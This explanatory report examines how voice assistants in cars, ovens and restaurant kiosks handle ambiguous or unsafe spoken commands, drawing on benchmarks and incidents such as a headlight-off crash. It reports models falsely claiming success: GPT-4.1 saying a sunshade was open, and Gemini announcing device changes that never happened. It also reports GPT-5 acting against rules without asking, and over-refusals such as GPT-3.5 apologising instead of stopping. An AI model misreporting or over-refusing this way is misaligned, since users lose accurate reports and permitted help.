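# How voice assistants in cars, appliances and kiosks should handle ambiguous or unsafe spoken commands

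## How a spoken command becomes an action in a machine

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests. The best-known ones run on phones and smart speakers, where they answer questions and play music. Manufacturers also build them into cars, ovens and restaurant ordering kiosks, where a spoken command can open a window, heat an oven or charge a customer for a meal. For years these assistants accepted little beyond a fixed set of phrases. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can interpret much freer speech, and carmakers have begun to use them. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Intent to Action* that Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have added ChatGPT-based features to their assistants and that BMW has announced a language model for its own.

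When people can phrase commands more freely, some commands will be ambiguous or unsafe. A command is ambiguous when it fits more than one action, device or setting, given the information the assistant has. It is unsafe when carrying it out could hurt someone, or when the speaker has no right to give it. "Turn off the lights" can be both in a moving car, because it could mean the cabin lights or the headlights, and turning off the headlights in the dark could cause a crash.

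### From the microphone to the lamp

Most assistants ignore speech until a small detector picks up a set phrase, called the wake word. In the racecar assistant that *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) describes, the phrase is "Hey Jarvis!"; the assistant replies "Hi!" and treats the next words as a command. The detector can miss the phrase, so the driver has to repeat it. It can also be triggered by a radio advert or a passenger's conversation, and the assistant then treats ordinary talk as a command. The assistant discards anything said before the wake word, even if it clarifies the command. If a driver complains about the glare from the back seat, then says the wake word and "turn off the lights", the assistant has lost the complaint that explains which lights the driver means. Some designs make an exception for stop commands. *VoiceGuard* (2026), which presents a voice-controlled robot arm for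 wheelchairs, includes a separate detector for stop and pause commands that is always on and works without a network.

A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tested this step in Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which OpenAI's recogniser Whisper transcribes the driver's speech and a language model picks a driving script. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop's microphone and repeated the set for each of four language models. Transcripts are usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The average for each run was between 9% and 17%, but some sentences had much higher error rates. "You drive too aggressively" lost its first word, which turned a complaint into an instruction. "I want to leave easily after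 the event" was transcribed as a Welsh sentence, with nine errors for eight spoken words. "Slow down and move to the right lane" once produced no text at all. In each case the system still chose a script, and for the empty text it chose a lane change to the left. Thirty commands are too few to show how often such errors happen in traffic, and Feakins and colleagues present them only as proof that the errors can happen.

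Even a perfect transcript leaves out the speaker's voice, so "Turn off the lights" reads the same whether it came from the driver, a child in the back or a film on a tablet. The wheelchair system sends raw audio to its language model after the wake phrase, which removes the separate transcription step and its errors on short commands. Most of the other designs discussed here work from text.

The system must then interpret the text. The older method is to match it to a fixed list of intents. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) applies this method to pedestrians who speak to automated vehicles. A classifier matches the sentence to one of the predefined intents, and the vehicle receives no command if the classifier's confidence is below 0.8. A language model can interpret phrasings that no engineer listed, such as "kill the lights"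 or "it's too bright in here", but its answer does not ordinarily come with a score that a simple rule could check. Both methods pass on only one interpretation, so at the next step a near tie between cabin lights and headlights is indistinguishable from a certain match.

A language model acts on the car through a tool call. It writes the name of a function and the values for its settings, and ordinary program code runs that function. In *VehicleWorld*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a simulated car cockpit with 30 modules, 250 functions and 680 adjustable properties. They point out that in ordinary function calling, the model doesn't have the car's current state unless it makes a call to look it up. When they gave the models the current state and had them write the desired new state directly, average accuracy over eight models rose from 51.1% to 61.5%. The benefit was uneven, as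 GPT-4o, the best of them at ordinary function calling, gained less than a point. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. For the lights, the missing facts would be how fast the car is moving, how dark it is outside and which lamps are on.

The last step is sending a signal to the lamp. Android Developers' *VehiclePropertyIds* lists the signals that software can read or set in a car running Android. It has separate switches for cabin, reading, footwell and steering-wheel lights, headlights, high beams, fog lights and hazard lights, but no entry for "the lights". Choosing the wrong switch can be harmless or dangerous, and a mix-up with headlights has already ended in a crash. Setting the cabin lights and setting the headlights require different software permissions, so a carmaker can let an assistant dim the cabin lights without letting it control the headlights.

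The assistant can also misreport the result to the driver. According to a comment in the e Foundation's copy of Android's vehicle code, the cabin-light switch may not match the state of the lamp, because an open door or an earlier voice command may have turned the lamp on. An assistant that reads the switch could tell the driver the light is off when it is on.

With three of the four language models that Feakins and colleagues tested, the whole chain took between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds on average. A car at 120 km/h covers roughly 60 to 120 metres in that time, so an action that was safe when the driver began to speak may no longer be safe when the signal arrives. Partly for this reason, many designs put a rule layer between the assistant and the machine. This layer is ordinary program code that blocks or changes actions by fixed rules. In *Talk to Me, Jarvis*, for example, a human operator's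 spoken command to a self-driving racecar passes through safety and state checks at a base station before it reaches the car.

### Five kinds of unclear command

Misheard words are the hardest errors to notice because the wrong text can still be a grammatical sentence. For example, nothing in "drive too aggressively" shows that a word is missing.

When a command does not identify the device, the recogniser may have transcribed the words correctly, but the request itself is ambiguous. The standard example is "Turn off the lights", which does not specify the lights to turn off.

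A command has unclear scope when the device is clear but the extent of the action is not. "Close the window" doesn't specify which window, and "make it warmer" doesn't specify whose seat. The state of the car often resolves the ambiguity. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), which simulates an in-car assistant with 58 functions, gives the example of a car with only one window open, where "close the window" has a single meaning. The assistant has to consult, in this order, safety and policy rules, the driver's explicit words, stored preferences, default values, and the situation in and around the car. It asks the driver only if two or more valid options remain.

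A command can also lack a value or a unit. "Set the oven to 200" means a roasting temperature in Celsius, but in Fahrenheit it means about 93 °C, which is barely enough to keep a dish warm. An oven accepts 200 on both scales, so its range doesn't show which one the user meant. In other cases the range does settle the unit. The climate function in CAR-bench accepts 16 to 28 °C, so a driver who asks for 72 degrees must mean Fahrenheit. Converting between units can also require more than the standard formula. Android Developers instructs programmers to use each car's own conversion table instead, and in its example 28 °C corresponds to 84.5 °F, while the formula gives 82.4 °F. Some commands omit the value entirely. When the simulated user in CAR-bench said "Turn on the fan", OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for a stored preference, found none, and broke the rules by setting the fan to level 1 without asking.

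The fifth kind is a request for a function that the machine lacks or that the assistant cannot reach. The language model may substitute a similar one. Kirmayr and colleagues removed the function that opens the sunshade and had the simulated user ask to open the sunroof, which may open only if the sunshade is open too. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, called the sunroof function twice and then reported that the sunshade was fully open.

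### Four kinds of unsafe command

A machine should not automatically carry out every clear command. Some are always dangerous, such as a request to disable an oven's overheating cut-out.

Many more commands are dangerous only in a particular machine state, which includes facts such as speed, darkness, an open oven door or a running cycle. Switching off the headlights, for example, is dangerous when driving on an unlit road but not when parked in a garage.

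Other commands are safe when one person gives them but not permitted when another does. Afroze and colleagues distinguish drivers, passengers, children and unknown speakers, and record whether the car has verified the speaker's identity.

Finally, the machine may pick up words that the speaker did not mean as a command to it, such as film dialogue, a passenger quoting someone, or a recording of the owner's voice that a stranger plays outside the car.

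The transcript contains very little of what separates these cases. Afroze and colleagues assume that the car gives the language model an accurate transcript, the speaker's role, the authentication result, any suspicion that the voice is a recording, and the vehicle's state. A real car has to get each of these from a sensor or another program, and any of them can be wrong.

### Seven possible responses

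A voice assistant needs more options than acting or refusing, because spoken commands can go wrong in many ways. The list below follows one that Afroze and colleagues made for a benchmark of 202 vehicle scenarios, but it also suits ovens and kiosks.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The request is clear, safe, permitted to this speaker and within the machine's functions | The driver of a parked car asks for 72 degrees |
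| Clarify | The request fits several actions, or lacks something the assistant needs in order to choose safely | "Turn off the lights", with cabin lights and headlights both on |
| Confirm | The assistant has identified the action, but safety, access or privacy calls for a yes, a PIN or a button press first | A passenger in a parked car says "Unlock all doors" |
| Refuse | The machine could perform the action, but it is unsafe now or this speaker may not order it | "Unlock the doors" at highway speed |
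| Hand over to manual control | The driver should do it with a physical or built-in control | "Turn off lane assist" at highway speed |
| Treat as an emergency | The words or the situation point to a medical, safety or driving emergency | The driver says "I can't breathe" |
| Say that the function does not exist | The assistant has no function for the request | "Open the sunshade", where the assistant has no control over it |

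Clarification and confirmation are easy to confuse because both end in a question. The assistant asks for clarification to find out which action the user meant. Once that is settled, it asks for confirmation to find out whether to go ahead. With spoken feedback, the assistant says what it is doing as it does it and doesn't wait for a reply. Refusing a command also differs from saying that a function does not exist, but "I can't do that" could mean either, so a driver who hears it doesn't know whether to stop the car and try again or give up.

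Two errors matter most in what follows. A wrong execution is when the assistant acts but should have asked, confirmed, refused or handed over. An over-refusal is when it refuses a command that was safe, clear and permitted. Over-refusal can also be dangerous. In tests by Feakins and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several generations old, responded to "Stop here please" with an apology and did not select the stop script.

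The right response to a command such as "unlock the doors" depends on more than the words. If the car is parked and the speaker is the authenticated driver, the assistant can act. If the car is parked but the assistant cannot tell who is speaking, Afroze and colleagues would have it ask for confirmation. At highway speed it should refuse, even if the driver asks. If it has no access to the locks, it should say so, whatever the speed. After a collision, with people trapped inside, the same command may be part of an emergency. Yet the Android signal that is finally sent is a single true-or-false value for each door, with no field for the car's speed or the speaker's identity. Some other part of the system has to take those into account before the signal is sent, or reject the signal when it arrives.

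### Four positions

Designers and researchers disagree about which response an assistant should favour when it is in doubt. One position is that it should act at once, say what it is doing and make any mistake easy to undo. A second is that it should ask a question whenever the meaning is uncertain. A third is that it should confirm risky commands and check who is speaking, even when the meaning is plain. A fourth is that some actions should be impossible to trigger by voice, and that neither the speaker nor the language model should be able to change those limits.

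If someone in a car on a dark motorway says "turn off the lights", the first assistant would switch something off and announce it, and the second would ask which lights. The third would ask for confirmation before turning off the headlights, and the fourth would leave them on. The choice between them depends largely on how reliably a language model can tell these situations apart, and on how much delay, questioning and refusal people will tolerate before they stop using the assistant.

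## What has gone wrong in cars, ovens and restaurant ordering

### Headlights off at night

The dark motorway example is real. On an unlit Chinese highway on the night of 25 February 2026, someone in a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV from a brand of the carmaker Geely, asked the car to turn off the reading light. The car also switched off its headlights, and soon afterwards it hit a barrier. Proof of such incidents is rare, but *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) cites a dashcam video of the crash and a company executive's confirmation.

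According to City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026), the car's Flyme Auto 2.0 software took "turn off the reading light" to mean "turn off all lighting". The request was clear, because a reading light is a particular lamp in the cabin, and the software should have switched off only that lamp. The press accounts do not include the speech recogniser's transcript, so the recogniser may have got the words wrong, or the next program may have misinterpreted a correct transcript.

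Someone then asked the assistant to turn the headlights back on. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that it answered that the "operation could not be completed". The news service Internet Info Agency (2026) instead reports that the system did not respond to repeated attempts to wake it. In both accounts, the people in the car could not undo the mistake by voice. Nobody reported injuries, according to the agency.

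Accounts differ on who gave the command. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) reports that a passenger triggered it by accident, while InsideEVs, Ismail and City News Service all attribute it to the driver. Accepting lighting commands only from the driver would have kept the headlights on if a passenger spoke, but not if the driver did.

It is also unclear which physical control remained. Owners of the brand told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on. InsideEVs and City News Service mention only the spoken attempt, and a lawyer who discussed liability with Gasgoo raised the lack of a physical emergency control only as a hypothetical. The lever probably would have worked, but a driver who didn't know that had almost no time to find out in the dark.

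The next evening Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo. Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026) reports that Mu said the company had already sent out a software update, after which drivers can switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand. As Mu described the update, a patched car that still took "reading light" for "all lighting" would darken the cabin but keep its headlights on. The part of his statement included in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) does not mention the failed attempt to turn the lights back on.

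Before the crash, the software chose the wrong action, and no program then checked that action against the car's speed and the darkness outside. The second failure has a more reliable fix, because a rule layer can block "headlights off" in a moving car at night without understanding speech. A clarification question would have helped only if the software had rated its interpretation as uncertain, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it did. A confirmation that named the headlights would have worked if the driver had listened to it before saying yes.

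### The same command in other cars

Within a day, drivers were posting videos of themselves trying to switch off their headlights by voice. A second Internet Info Agency article (2026) lists results for five makes, and Gasgoo reports a result for other Lynk & Co models.

| Car | Asking for the lights to go off while driving |
|---|---|
| Zeekr models | "Turn off all lights" switched off the headlights |
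| Deepal S05 | The same command switched off the exterior lights at once |
| XPeng | Worked only through a shortcut that the owner had set up beforehand |
| Xiaomi | Voice could switch off the headlights only in Park |
| Tesla | The car prompted the driver to park first |
| Other Lynk & Co models | The system refused while the car was in Drive |

Zeekr's customer service said that its cars do not normally support this command while driving, but owners found the opposite. Both may be right, because Ismail, drawing on the site CnEVPost, reports that cars mostly blocked specific commands to switch off the headlights, while vaguer ones about "all" lights got through on some models. This would happen if engineers had blocked the headlight command but forgotten that a second command also controls the headlights. A check on the signal to the headlights themselves would work however the driver phrased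 the command. Deepal's customer service said only that "actual operation takes precedence", so owners had to test the command themselves.

These were informal tests by owners in their own cars. The summaries don't give the speed, the software version or the number of attempts, so readers can't use the table to rank the makes. It does show that the safeguard was available at the time. The Lynk & Co Z20 lacked it, although some of the company's other models had it. Gasgoo calls such a check technically easy and suggests that different teams within a company may have made different choices. Chinese standards expected in 2027 would make the safeguard mandatory for headlights.

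### Ovens that heated overnight

With ovens, unlike headlights, the danger lies in switching them on. The best-known oven cases date from 2019, before assistants used large language models. June sold a connected oven with a camera inside, and owners could preheat it from a phone app or through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. In Amazon's *Introducing Cooking Capabilities in the Alexa Smart Home Skill API* (2018), June's co-founder Matt Van Horn praised voice control for letting people preheat the oven while mixing ingredients and stop it without taking off their oven mitts.

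At least three June ovens came on in the middle of the night and heated to 400°F (about 204°C) or more, according to a report by The Verge that Gallagher cited in the Daily Dot. The first documented case was in May 2019. According to a copy of The Verge's report on CodeProject, an owner had roasted potatoes at about 5 p.m. and left them in the oven to cool. At 1:20 a.m. the oven switched itself on and baked them at 425°F for four hours and 32 minutes.

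Van Horn said the owners were at fault and had started the preheating by accident from a device such as a phone. Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* adds that June blamed the Alexa connection in one instance and a possible stray tap in the app in another. These explanations come from the company, and the press reports cite no outside examination of the ovens. At most one of the June cases is a probable voice failure, and it is unknown whether Alexa misheard a request, reacted to a television or acted on something a person really said.

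The cause matters less for prevention. The oven accepted a command to heat without any sign that a person was awake and near it. If it had required a button press on its front panel, it would have stayed cold in all three kitchens, whether the command came from a voice, a phone in a pocket or a software fault. But an owner on the way home cannot press a button in the kitchen, so this would have ruled out remote preheating. Van Horn told The Spoon that most customers really liked that feature. A milder safeguard is to ask for confirmation on the phone or speaker and keep the oven off if nobody answers, as would have happened with a sleeping owner.

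The Spoon reports that June instead promised a software release for September 2019 that would let owners disable remote preheating but leave it on by default. An owner who never heard of the problem would therefore keep the old behaviour. For the following year, June planned to use the door sensor and camera to detect an empty oven and turn off the heat after a set time. This would not have protected the owner whose oven had potatoes in it.

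### Restaurant orders

A drive-through assistant can do less damage. An error usually means a wrong meal or bill, which the customer may catch before driving away. McDonald's began testing an automated order taker from IBM in 2021. The test eventually reached more than 100 US restaurants, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). In June 2024 the chain confirmed that it was ending the test, and a memo to franchisees set 26 July as the deadline for switching the system off.

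ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes a 2023 TikTok video in which the drive-thru assistant appears to add one order of chicken nuggets after another while the laughing customers ask it to stop. Other posts show ice cream with ketchup and butter, and items from a neighbouring car's order. Unnamed sources told CNBC that the system also had trouble with accents and dialects.

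These faults occur at different steps. Trouble with accents is a recognition error. When the system took a neighbour's order, the microphone had picked up someone talking to a different speaker post. With the nuggets, the system identified the item correctly but failed to apply the correction, which in a car would be like ignoring "stop". Customers could catch all three faults if a screen listed the order and asked them to confirm it before the kitchen started. For cases like the nuggets, the system also needs a rule that brings in an employee as soon as a customer objects twice. How often any of these faults happened is unknown. McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy, while IBM called it "fast and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions".

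McDonald's has since returned to voice ordering. In June 2026 it was testing a Google-powered system called ArchIQ at five US locations. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) describes a video in which the assistant pauses to process changes, then shows the finished order and total on a screen before asking the customer to pull ahead. The franchise owner who posted the video wrote that 90% of orders had gone through "without human escalations". By September the company was planning a US rollout from 2027 and reporting accuracy above 90%, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). The two figures measure different things, because an order that no employee touched can still be wrong. The new system also weighs bags before they leave the window, which can catch mistakes that nobody noticed during the conversation.

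Taco Bell's problems with voice ordering became public in August 2025, when more than 500 of its US locations used it. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* describes two widely shared clips. In one, a customer "seemingly crashed the system" by ordering 18,000 cups of water. In the other, a man grew angrier as the assistant repeatedly asked him to add drinks to his order.

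The famous clip may show the safeguard working. IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* describes the same request as a trick for reaching a person. The customer calmly asks for 18,000 cups, and the system connects him to an employee almost at once. If that account is right, the assistant did not accept the order, and transferring the customer was a sound response. A cap on quantities would also have worked. The repeated question about drinks is a clearer failure. The assistant either did not recognise the man's refusals or kept prompting him despite them, when it should have taken the first "no" as final.

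Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, described both good and bad experiences with voice AI at the time. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* reports that the chain was working out which tasks to leave to people. By July 2026, Taco Bell had expanded voice AI to more than 890 restaurants across 38 states, as Revell reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* (2026). Three months later, in *Yum! Brands executive pushes back against AI hate*, Rogelberg (2026) quoted the parent company's chief legal officer as saying that the system was helping restaurants keep their staff.

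Independent measurements are scarce. In 2025 the research firm Intouch Insight sent mystery shoppers to three chains and analysed 120 visits in which a voice assistant took the order. Employees stepped in on 22% of them. The Next Web's *Taco Bell’s voice AI expansion* gives the rates as 30% at Taco Bell, 33% at Wendy's and 3% at Bojangles, though much of the article praises Hi Auto, which supplies the Bojangles system. If each chain received about 40 visits, which fits the percentages, the Bojangles figure rests on a single intervention. The gap between 1 in 40 and 12 in 40 is still too wide to be explained by chance alone, but it doesn't show which assistant was better at detecting orders it couldn't handle, because some of Taco Bell's interventions may have been transfers like the one triggered by the 18,000-cup order.

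Intouch also compared order accuracy. Tech Times UK gives 83% for AI-driven drive-throughs, against an industry benchmark of 87%. Even at the benchmark rate, about one order in eight goes wrong, which puts the IBM and Taco Bell clips in proportion. The automated lanes were roughly 21 seconds faster, though customers often had to repeat themselves.

### When the assistant reports a success that never happened

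In September 2026, users of Wear OS, Google's software for watches, reported a failure that was harder to notice than the earlier ones. When they asked Google's assistant Gemini to control lights, air conditioners and other devices at home, it told them it had done so, but nothing had happened. *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google later said it had fixed the problem.

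The failure came after recognition and interpretation. Either the command never reached the device or the device did not carry it out, but the assistant still announced success. It needed to check the device's state after sending the command and tell the user if the lamp had not changed. A clarification question or a confirmation would not have helped, because the assistant may have understood the request correctly. Horne mentions no injury or damage. A user can see whether a lamp has changed, but someone who turns off a heater from another building can rely only on what the assistant reports. Any design that acts first and relies on spoken feedback to expose mistakes therefore needs that feedback to be accurate.

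In contrast, some drivers later found that Gemini had stopped controlling their home devices through Android Auto, the system that puts a phone's apps on a car's screen. Gemini told one driver, who had used it for months to switch on the air conditioning, that it "cannot control smart home devices through Google Maps while driving". The driver could not tell from this wording whether the function was missing or Gemini was refusing for safety. Another user found that the same commands still worked in the Gemini app. Horne could not establish whether Google had changed a rule or introduced a bug. If it was a bug, the result was an over-refusal, and an accurate message would have told the driver to use the app.

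### What nobody counts

All of these cases became known because someone posted a video or a complaint. Gasgoo writes that owners of the brand had noticed the headlight problem long before the crash and had been sharing the high-beam trick. Each of those earlier blackouts was a near miss, and none led to a public fix. Techdirt's *Rogue 'Smart' Ovens Again Highlight How Dumb Tech Is Often The Smarter* quotes the owner whose potatoes burnt as saying that he might never have realised the oven had come on if it had been empty. Other June ovens could have heated up and cooled down while their owners slept.

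Public databases do not fill the gap, because a count of their entries would largely measure press attention. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers use to look up failures of AI systems, gives a harmless prank its own number, Incident 1274, under which it files *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) and two other reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that compiles entries from news articles with the help of AI. One of its entries, *Automated Braking Systems Fail in Tesla, Lynk & Co 02 and Xiaomi* (2024), combines separate braking faults in three makes of car.

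Recall registers miss some failures for a different reason. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026), Lynk & Co sent out its update without formally recalling the cars. If that is right, a crash that made international news would not appear in a list of recalls. Industry insiders told Global Times that carmakers can often repair such faults over the air, where older petrol cars would have needed a full recall. Faults that are easier to repair are therefore less likely to be officially recorded.

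Some restaurant chains publish totals. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) reports that the chain takes 1.1 million voice orders a month, with half as many needing staff help as in January. QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026) summarises a release in which Bojangles and Hi Auto claim more than a million orders a week and a 98% success rate. At that rate, some 20,000 orders a week do not succeed. The companies choose what counts as success, and they may include orders where the customer accepted the wrong drink and drove off.

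No such total exists for cars and ovens. June referred to "the few June owners" with accidental preheats but did not say how many remote preheats had gone as intended. In its apology, Lynk & Co did not say how often drivers adjust their lights by voice. The fault in the Z20 could have occurred once in a thousand lighting commands or once in ten million. The rate matters a great deal in deciding whether the car should ask a question before every change to the lights, but it hardly affects the case for blocking "headlights off" at speed, which would barely inconvenience drivers.

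## The case for acting at once and making mistakes easy to undo

Few spoken commands can cause a crash. Most ask for a song, a fan speed or a timer, and a wrong result wastes a few seconds. People also tend to speak to a machine because their hands or eyes are busy, as when driving or kneading dough, and a question takes up some of the attention they were trying to save. If the assistant plays the wrong album, the driver hears it almost at once and says "no, the live one", which takes about as long as answering "Which album?" would have. The driver has to make that correction only when the assistant guesses wrong, but would have to answer a question every time if the assistant always asked.

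Interface designers have made a similar argument about computer screens. In the List Apart article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Aza Raskin argues that people who have clicked "Okay" on countless warnings will click it on the next one without thinking. More prominent warnings only make them hurry. The game Guild Wars made players type a character's name before deleting it, but Raskin objects that this draws attention to the typing and away from the decision. He recommends letting the software act and making the action reversible. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calls the confirmation box "completely ineffective" for the same reason. A driver could just as easily fall into the habit of saying "yes" to a car. However, Raskin's examples are documents, emails and calendar entries, which a computer can restore from a copy, whereas an oven cannot reverse the burning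 of a meal.

### Grounding and spoken feedback

The theory behind this view comes from research on human conversation. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) point out that speakers need evidence that their listeners have understood them. Grounding, the process of establishing this understanding, succeeds when both people believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The speaker first presents an utterance. The listener may notice nothing, notice only that someone spoke, hear the words correctly, or understand what the speaker meant. The listener then accepts the utterance by giving some sign of understanding.

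A voice assistant can fail at any of the same points. It may miss the wake word and detect nothing, or transcribe the command correctly but pick the wrong lamp. A chime shows the driver only that the assistant detected something. "Turning off the lights" shows that it got the words right, but not which lights it chose. "Turning off the reading lights" shows both. People also check that they have understood which person or thing is meant. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park" and the listener checks by replying with the man's name. When the exact words matter, people repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries read the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. An oven should likewise repeat both the number and the unit, as in "preheating to 200 degrees Fahrenheit".

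Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that people in conversation try to minimise their joint effort. Saying something rough and repairing it is often less work than planning a perfect sentence. Delay causes problems in live speech, partly because listeners misread silence. A driver who hears nothing for three seconds may say "next song" again and skip two. Spoken feedback fills that silence, and a driver who is happy with it doesn't have to answer.

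Davies (2006) tested this account on recorded dialogue and found stronger support for a less cooperative principle, that each speaker minimises their own effort. If so, drivers will keep commands short and leave the assistant to work out the rest, which is a reason not to burden them with questions. But they may also leave mistakes uncorrected because fixing them takes effort.

Companies that make assistants recommend spoken feedback as the default. Google's developer guide *Confirmations* advises that most replies include the details the assistant understood, and that users be able to correct them, for example by saying "No, 7 AM", without starting again. It reserves explicit confirmation for actions that are difficult to undo, and an older copy of the page calls such cases "rare". Nuance's *Requesting confirmation* warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of an exchange.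 According to WWDC Notes' *Design App Shortcuts*, Apple wants a final confirmation only for consequential actions, such as payments, deletions or a calendar invitation to a large group. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects language models that act on a user's behalf to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

None of these companies recommends acting first regardless of the stakes. Amazon's *Be trustworthy* recommends giving feedback without asking a question only when a mistake is both unlikely and minor, and it acknowledges that spoken actions can be hard to undo. The companies' advice therefore depends on knowing which actions can be undone.

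### What undoing requires

Undoing works as a safeguard only if the user notices the mistake in time, the reverse command works, and no harm is done first. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set similar requirements for AI agents that change files and databases. There must be a record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi leave out noticing the mistake because they ask whether an action is reversible at all, but with a machine in a kitchen or a car, noticing is often the hardest part.

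To make a command easy to undo, the assistant has to save the old settings before it changes them. "Turn everything on" does not reverse "turn everything off", because it also lights the lamps that were off before. But restoring saved settings can erase later changes. When Waghmare and Sufi restored text files from a saved copy, they recovered the original text but erased whatever another person had added in the meantime. In a car, "undo that" could erase a temperature that a passenger has just chosen. It is safer to restore a setting only if nobody has changed it since the assistant did.

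Choosing music passes all three tests. If the assistant plays the wrong song, the driver hears the mistake and can say "go back" to return to the previous one, without harm. Changing the volume is riskier, because if the recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty", the sudden noise may startle the driver before they can correct it. A limit on sudden increases would therefore help more than feedback.

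Whether an oven should start preheating at once depends on whether anyone is in the kitchen. Someone standing beside the oven hears "preheating to 425 degrees" and can cancel before it gets hot. The owner of the June oven was asleep and could not have used even a perfect command to switch it off. O'Reilly's *Temporary Undo* describes a technique, used by Gmail for sent messages, in which the software waits a few seconds before acting so that the user can cancel. An oven could announce the temperature and wait ten seconds, which would add little to a preheat that already takes minutes. But this treats silence as consent, which is reasonable only if there is some evidence that a person is there.

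Headlights pass only the first test. The driver notices the darkness immediately, but in the Lynk & Co crash the spoken command to restore the lights failed. Even with a working command, a car at 120 km/h would travel roughly 130 to 190 metres in the dark, assuming the driver takes two seconds to react and speak and the system then takes as long to process the command as Feakins and colleagues measured.

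Some actions fall between reversible and irreversible, and *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes them separately as "compensable". A restaurant can replace or refund a wrong burger, but neither helps a customer with an allergy who has already eaten it. Designers can also limit the damage in advance. *EvoUndo* (2026) describes GoEX, a 2024 system by Patil and colleagues that lets a language model act first and relies on either undoing the action or confining its possible damage. An oven could similarly end a remote preheat after half an hour unless someone presses a button.

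People can easily overestimate how much can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 software tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 that change anything, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes information that has already reached outsiders. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 kept the same grade, and 67 were graded more severe. These are draft grades for software tools, and they don't show how often people use each one. The results for car or oven functions could differ greatly. Still, if written rules leave this much room for disagreement, a carmaker should test its undo commands in the car before relying on them.

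### When "stop" and "off" are safe

In one version of this view, an assistant should always obey "stop" and "off" immediately, even if it questions other commands. Google's voice guidelines similarly advise against confirming "stop" or "cancel", and Amazon's allow it only when the user would lose significant data or progress. But in both guides, "stop" mainly means leaving a voice app. Stopping a machine can end something that was keeping people safe.

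A voice assistant should act at once when it thinks it has heard a command to turn off a cooktop burner. Turning the burner off by mistake only delays a meal, but stopping to ask "Which burner?" while oil is smoking may let the kitchen catch fire. The assistant would do better to turn all the burners off and say so. A window closing on a child's fingers should also stop at once.

The rule fails for headlights on a dark road and wipers in heavy rain, because the driver can't see without them. It also fails for lane assist at highway speed. Even "stop" is ambiguous in a moving car, since braking in the fast lane of a motorway can cause the collision the passenger feared.

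A better rule is to obey at once when a command makes the machine safer. The safe setting is off for a burner and on for headlights at night. For door locks, it is locked before a collision and unlocked after one. The assistant therefore needs data on the machine's state to apply the rule, and if a sensor reports that state wrongly, a fixed list of "safe" words will not correct the error.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead describes a self-driving taxi that turns every request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", then asks the passenger to confirm it before acting. This protects against a misheard word, but a passenger who urgently needs to get out has to answer a question first. If traffic behind allows, the taxi could start slowing gently while it asks. Slowing is easy to reverse, and it saves time if the answer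 is yes.

### Acting in an emergency

The case for acting without asking is strongest in emergencies, when delay does the most harm and the person may be unable to answer. If a driver says "I can't breathe", the assistant should start calling an ambulance and say that it is doing so, rather than ask whether the driver wants an ambulance or a hospital. If it has misunderstood, the driver can cancel or explain to the operator, and a mistaken call does far less harm than a missed one. Even in an emergency, the assistant need not take the words literally. If a driver with chest pain says "stop here" in a tunnel, a car that can drive itself should look for the nearest safe place to pull over.

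This works only if the assistant recognises the emergency. Afroze and colleagues included 16 emergencies in their benchmark. GPT-4o and two Gemini models recognised all of them, while two open models did worse: Llama 3.1 8B missed four and Llama 3.2 3B missed eight. Sixteen cases are too few for much confidence, because a model that misses one emergency in six would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The Llama models are old, but they were the only two that ran on a local computer. A car may have to rely on a small local model when it has no mobile signal, which is when its driver is least able to get help some other way.

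### The reply from the other positions

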